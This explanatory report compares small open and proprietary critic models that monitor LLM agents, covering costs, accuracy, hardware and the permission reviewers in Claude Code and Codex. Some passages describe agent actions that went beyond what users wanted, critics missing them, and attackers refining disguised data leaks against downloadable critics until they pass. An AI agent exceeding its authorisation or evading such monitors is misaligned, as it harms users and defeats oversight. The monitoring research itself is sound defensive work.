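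Small critics often benefit from seeing the correct answer, though large ones can too. On AgentJudgeBench's hard requests, the correct plan helped the three open-weight judges and made little difference to the three proprietary ones, but GPT-OSS-120B, a large model, gained the most. When critics searched for decisive errors without the answer, AgenTracer-8B lost more accuracy than Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-4.1 lost the most.

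A small critic that matches a large one when given the correct answer may do worse when judging a live agent, because it won't have the answer then.

### When to stay silent

Calling a critic less often can make it more useful, particularly if it is weak. In the earlier airline example, the agent fails 30 of 100 requests. The small critic rescues 6 of these but spoils 5 of the 70 good runs, while the large one rescues 15 and spoils 2. Now suppose that 60 of the requests are routine, with 6 failures among them, and 40 are difficult, with 24 failures. If each critic rescues and spoils the same shares of both kinds, the net gains in completed requests are:

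| Critic | Called on every request | Called only on difficult requests |
|---|---|---|
| Small | +1.0 | +3.7 |
| Large | +13.0 | +11.5 |

The small critic does more harm than good on routine requests, because most of these runs would succeed without it and it can spoil them. The large critic is still worth calling on routine requests. Skipping the small critic on them therefore narrows the gap between the two from 12 requests to about 8.

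Calling the critic only for difficult requests works only if the system can tell which requests are difficult before it knows the outcome. One option is to have the actor propose several actions and to call the critic only when they differ. But if the actor makes the same mistake in every proposal, the critic won't be called.

However, reviewing an agent's actions less often isn't always better. Gandhi and colleagues' coding agents did best with the more frequent critiques, which came from critics trained to object only on clear evidence. A critic can review often and still be restrained if it seldom objects.

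OpenHands tested a simple form of this, in which the agent attempts a task up to eight times and stops once the critic scores an attempt above 0.5. With the best critic, this took 1.35 attempts on average and solved 17.7 percentage points more of the 148 tasks than random choice, about the same gain as picking the best of eight. But the benchmark-trained critic also gained 12.9 points, even though its choices among eight attempts were worse than chance. A gain in this test is therefore weak evidence that a critic's judgement is good.

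Restraint also means ignoring minor faults. After Rosset and colleagues had developed the Universal Verifier by hand, they let an AI research agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 continue improving it. The agent changed the judge's instructions to ask whether a reasonable user would call the output useful, and to list faults too small to matter, such as an approximate walking time. These changes corrected more than ten cases in which the judge had failed a run over a minor issue. A small critic could use the same instructions, but it would still have to recognize which faults are minor.

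## What small open critics cost and who can use them

A check by a small model is cheap, but a company that runs a critic pays for more than the checks. The expected cost of one task is roughly

C = a + n·k + f·F + m·M − s·b

Here a is what the actor would cost alone, n is the number of checks, and k is the price of each check. The expected numbers of false alarms and misses per task are f and m, and F and M are the costs of each false alarm and each miss. In the last term, s is the number of steps the critic saves and b is the price of each step. If the critic's advice makes the actor take more steps, s is negative.

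When an action can't be undone, the errors a critic misses can matter more than any other cost. Suppose 1 in 100 of the airline agent's cancellations is wrong, and each wrong one costs $300. A small critic costs 1 cent per check and misses 20% of the wrong cancellations. A large one costs 20 cents per check and misses 10%, with the same number of false alarms. Misses then cost an average of 60 cents per cancellation with the small critic and 30 cents with the large one. Including the price of the check, the large critic is 11 cents cheaper per cancellation.

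A weak critic may not be worth running even if it is free. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study of automatic reviewers for code patches. When accepting a bad patch was treated as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, the best policy with every version of the reviewer was to reject every patch, which requires no reviewer.

### The price of a solved issue

Gandhi and colleagues published the costs of their coding experiments, which provide real numbers for part of the formula. The costs below include both the agent and the critic. The small critic is the distilled 8-billion-parameter model, and the last column is the cost per issue divided by the success rate.

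| Agent | Critic | Cost per issue | Issues solved | Cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | $0.05 | 8.8% | $0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | Small | $0.04 | 13.8% | $0.29 |
| Qwen3-32B | Opus 4.6, high-level advice | $0.27 | 26.8% | $1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | Opus 4.6, detailed advice | $0.34 | 40.6% | $0.83 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | None | $0.08 | 20.0% | $0.40 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Small | $0.03 | 25.2% | $0.12 |
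| Qwen3-Next-80B | Opus 4.6, high-level advice | $0.17 | 38.2% | $0.45 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Opus 4.6, detailed advice | $0.24 | 48.0% | $0.50 |

With either agent, the small critic gives the lowest cost per solved issue, lower even than using no critic. That matters to someone with a fixed budget and more issues than it can cover. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, $100 would buy about 345 solved issues with the small critic and 100 with Opus as the critic.

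Most companies have a limited number of issues and want as many of them solved as possible. For them, the dearer critic is the better purchase if a solved issue is worth more than

V = (difference in cost per issue) / (difference in success rate)

For Qwen3-32B, Opus's high-level advice costs 23 cents more per issue than the small critic's and solves 13 more issues in every hundred, so V, the extra cost of each additional issue solved, is about $1.75. For Qwen3-Next it is about $1.09. With detailed advice from Opus, V falls to $1.11 for Qwen3-32B and $0.93 for Qwen3-Next. Few companies would value a repaired bug at less than $2, so on these figures most of them should pay for Opus. They should also work out the cost of using Opus as the agent itself, which Gandhi and colleagues didn't test.

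Adding the cost of human review makes the case for Opus stronger. Suppose an engineer spends $5 worth of time reviewing each patch the agent submits. Qwen3-32B submitted a patch for 65.8% of issues with the small critic and for 82.4% with Opus, and most of those patches were wrong. Each solved issue then costs about $24 with the small critic and $16 with Opus. Opus becomes the cheaper option per solved issue once a review costs more than about 42 cents, which is 25 seconds of an engineer's time at $60 an hour.

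### Where the savings come from

At the rates the researchers used, Opus 4.6 cost $5.50 per million input tokens and $27.50 per million output tokens, compared with $0.05 and $0.20 for Qwen3-8B. Opus was therefore 110 times as expensive for input and nearly 140 times as expensive for output, but the whole system cost only five or six times as much with Opus as the critic as it did with the small critic. The gap was smaller because both totals include the cost of the agent, and because prompt caching lets a model reread unchanged parts of the log at a tenth of the normal input rate.

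Qwen3-32B took 25 steps on average with Opus's high-level advice. If Opus wrote a critique every five steps and the agent cost no more than 4 cents, each critique cost roughly 4.5 cents. A newer model that gave equally good advice at half that price would lower Qwen3-32B's break-even value from $1.75 to about 90 cents.

The small critic's most striking saving comes from the last term of the formula. The critic cut the total for Qwen3-Next from 8 cents to 3 because the agent finished in fewer steps, and Gandhi and colleagues report a fall from 7 cents to 3 for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B repeated the same command three times in a row in nearly every run, and it submitted a patch in only 58% of runs without a critic but almost always with one. A simple program that stops repetitive runs, or tells the agent to submit after a certain number of steps, might achieve part of the same saving without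 a critic. An agent that already finishes quickly has fewer steps to cut.

### Renting the machine

Gandhi and colleagues priced their trained critics at the public rate for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. A provider can offer that rate because many customers share the same model. A company with its own trained critic may have to rent a graphics processor (GPU) and pay for it even when the critic is not in use.

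Kim and colleagues calculated the cost of Web-Shepherd, their critic for web agents, from the price of renting one A100 GPU at $1.19 an hour. They found it about ten times cheaper than GPT-4o-mini and a hundred times cheaper than GPT-4o. There is a strong case for a cheap critic in this setting because scoring five proposed actions at every step requires many evaluations. They estimate that a search through WebArena's 812 tasks guided by GPT-4o would cost about $14,000, or $17 per task.

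The abstract presents the tenfold saving alongside a gain of 10.9 points in the agent's success rate, but the saving is for the critic with 3 billion parameters and the gain is for the one with 8 billion. The smaller critic's gain was 8.5 points. If running costs grow in proportion to size, the larger critic would cost about a quarter as much as GPT-4o-mini.

The calculation also assumes a busy GPU. At $1.19 an hour, a month's rent is about $870. A critic that is ten times cheaper at full use loses its whole cost advantage if it runs less than 10% of the time, about two and a half hours a day. In the coding figures, choosing the small critic over Opus saved 23 cents per issue with Qwen3-32B, so a company would need about 3,800 issues a month to cover the rent. Below that volume, the proprietary critic could be both cheaper and better.

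### Fewer checks

The number of checks is often easier to change than their price. Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, measured the effect on ALFWorld's household tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B as both actor and critic:

| Use of the critic | Tokens per task | Tasks completed | Tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50,000 | 33.0% | 152,000 |
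| At every step | 282,000 | 62.0% | 455,000 |
| Only when the actor is unsure | 56,000 | 78.3% | 72,000 |

Selective checking used a fifth as many tokens as constant checking, and the actor completed more tasks. The system decides when to check by measuring the actor's uncertainty, which it calculates from the probabilities the actor assigns to the permitted actions. The method therefore works only if the actor's owner makes those probabilities available.

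Park and colleagues derive a rule for when a check pays. Let p be the probability that the actor's next action is wrong, ρ the chance that the critic corrects a wrong action, γ the value of a correction and c the price of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

p > c/(ρ·γ)

Suppose correcting an error is worth $2. If a critic like Opus costs 4.5 cents per check and corrects half of all errors, it is worth running whenever the chance that an action is wrong is above 4.5%. Qwen3-8B costs a tenth of a cent to read 20,000 tokens, so even if it corrects only a quarter of errors, the threshold is 0.2% and it is worth running on nearly every action.

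But the rule leaves out false alarms. If the small critic spoils 2% of correct actions, and a spoiled action does as much harm as a correction does good, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 7.6%. Nearly all of that increase would remain if the checks were free. The main reason for a company to limit a small critic's checks is therefore the critic's mistakes, while price matters more with a large critic.

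The money for a critic could instead be spent on a larger actor. In the same study, a 7-billion-parameter actor with a 3-billion-parameter critic completed 76.9% of tasks, and a 14-billion-parameter actor without a critic completed 77.2%.

### Hardware and waiting time

The memory a critic needs depends on its size and on the length of the run it reads. Each parameter takes two bytes in the usual 16-bit format, or half a byte if the user compresses the weights to 4 bits. While the critic reads, the GPU also stores a set of numbers for every token. For the Qwen3 models, their published dimensions give these approximate requirements:

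| Critic | Weights, 16 bits | Weights, 4 bits | Extra for a run of 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8 GB | 2 GB | 5 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 GB | 4 GB | 5 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 66 GB | 16 GB | 9 GB |

The two smaller models fit on one L40S, a data-centre GPU with 48 GB of memory, and Gandhi and colleagues used eight of these to serve their open models. The 32-billion-parameter model needs either two smaller cards or one 80 GB card such as the A100, which would have room for only one long run at a time. The model could fit on a good consumer card if compressed to 4 bits, but compression can make a model less accurate, so a compressed critic needs to be tested separately.

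A larger critic also makes the actor wait longer. To write each token, a GPU must read all of the model's weights from its memory. An A100 can read about 2,000 GB a second, so with 16-bit weights it writes at most about 120 tokens a second with Qwen3-8B and 30 with Qwen3-32B. A critique of 250 tokens takes at least 2 seconds with the smaller model and 8 with the larger, plus the time to read the log. That delay is acceptable for a coding agent that gets a critique every five steps, but a customer in a conversation would notice it at every reply.

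A critic that returns only a verdict is much faster, since it may need to write only one token. Proprietary models can also be quick despite their size, because their owners spread them over many GPUs. If conversations become slow, the OpenHands documentation recommends running the critic only when the agent sends a message or finishes, and allowing fewer rounds of revision.

### The reviewers that AI companies use

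The large AI companies face the same costs in their own coding agents, and they have chosen proprietary reviewers. In March 2026, Anthropic added an "auto mode" to Claude Code in which a critic replaces most requests for the user's permission, as Willison (2026) noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the critic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier model, and the company kept its cost down in three ways:

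- File reads and edits inside the user's project skip the critic, because they are harmless or easy to undo.
- For every other action, the critic first writes a single token, yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt.
- Only if it blocks does the model reason at length, and it can then reuse nearly all of the input from the cache.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked only 0.4%. About nine calls in ten therefore didn't need the expensive reasoning. A false alarm usually leads to just one retry, since the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. The critic did worse on misses, letting through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of these misses, its reasoning identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

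OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment on the user's computer. When Codex asks to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request. OpenAI reports that this reviewer approves about 99% of requests, and that sessions stop to wait for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

Hosted critics are now free for many users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August 2026 that customers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would no longer pay for the critic's tokens. OpenHands also offered its hosted critic for free in mid-2026. A small open critic can't be cheaper than a free hosted one, although a company can start charging again.

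The same announcement compares the critic with the human reviewer it replaces. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the critic blocked 89% of the same commands. This was Anthropic's own study, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Even so, human approval looks expensive and unreliable compared with any competent critic.

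A company that builds its own agent could also prompt a small proprietary model. This avoids renting hardware and training a critic, but the evidence on quality is mixed. As a critic of web actions, GPT-4o-mini cost ten times as much as Web-Shepherd and barely helped. Among newer models, GPT-5-mini was one of the two best judges of phone runs, while GPT-5.4 mini judged long desktop runs less accurately than the open Qwen 3.6 27B.

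### What weights allow

Organizations that can't send their records to another company, such as some hospitals and banks, may prefer a small open critic even if it costs more, because they can run it on their own machines. This protects the data only if the actor runs there too. In the AWS experiment, the actor was Claude Sonnet 4, so the customer's messages went to a proprietary model regardless of which critic read them. A local critic would at least avoid sending them to a second company.

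The owner of the weights can also train the critic on local rules, as the AWS researchers did separately for airlines and shops. For a short policy, putting the rules in a prompt may be enough, and that can be done with any model. Training is more useful when particular mistakes are hard to recognize, such as the unfulfilled security obligations that prompted models mostly missed.

A downloaded critic stays the same until its owner changes it, so a vendor's update can't invalidate the thresholds and error rates a company has measured. By contrast, Vaughan (2026), in *Purpose-Built Agent Models*, reports that on 16 April 2026 OpenAI replaced the model name "gpt-5.4" in Codex's reviewer with "codex-auto-review", through settings that OpenAI can change remotely. Users who had tested the old reviewer would have had to test again to know whether its behaviour had changed. The drawback of a downloaded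 critic is that it doesn't improve unless its owner updates it.

Anyone can examine a critic with public weights, count its errors on new cases and publish the results without the developer's permission. Outsiders can test proprietary critics too, but on the owner's terms. For example, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British safety company, to attack its critic for two weeks. After Anthropic strengthened the critic, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Companies can also publish a critic's rules while keeping its weights secret. OpenAI's *Auto-review* points readers to the critic's full policy in a public repository.

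### What ownership costs

A company that trains its own critic has to keep it working, and the fee for the teacher's critiques is a small part of that expense. At the estimated 4.5 cents per critique, the 4,532 examples that Gandhi and colleagues collected from CWM-32B's runs would have cost about $200. It costs more to employ engineers to build test tasks, run the training, check the results and repeat all this when something changes.

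How often a critic needs retraining depends on what it learned. The Xiaomi critic helped most with the agents whose mistakes it was trained on. Gandhi and colleagues' critic for coding depended less on which agents produced its training data. When they trained it only on runs by CWM-32B, it still raised the success rates of Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-32B by 3.6 and 2.6 points, compared with 5.2 and 5.0 when the training runs came from two agents. Such a critic may therefore still help a new agent, though by less.

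Open weights also help attackers. Someone who wants an agent to leak data can download the critic and try thousands of ways to disguise the leak on their own computer until the critic approves one. With a proprietary critic, the attacker has to send each attempt to the owner's service, where the owner may notice. A company can reduce the risk by keeping its trained version private, though an attacker could still test attacks on the public model it started from.

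An attack developed on one model sometimes works on another, so secrecy is not complete protection. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs optimized attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and tried them on other agents. The attacks succeeded in 5.8% of 720 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its reviewer on, and in none against three newer Claude models with auto mode. The evaluation used a July 2026 version of Codex, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

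Some defences don't depend on secrecy. Anthropic's critic sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read. The critic never reads web pages, so it can't follow instructions in them, and the agent can't use its explanations to persuade the critic to approve a bad action. A small open critic could work the same way, if it can judge the action without that content.

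Many small critics also depend on a proprietary model for their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have long restricted the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. Whether a critic for a company's own agent counts as a competing model depends on the contract in force, and the question is more likely to arise if the company sells or releases the critic than if it uses it internally. It is safer for a company to settle this before it collects the data, because it can't easily remove the proprietary model's influence from a finished critic.

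Developers can train a small open critic without a proprietary teacher. AgenTracer-8B learned from corrections by DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are open, and Caddie's critic learned from whether the actor succeeded. The AWS critic learned from its own comments, but the conversations it commented on contained Claude's messages and tool calls, so its training input still included a proprietary model's outputs.
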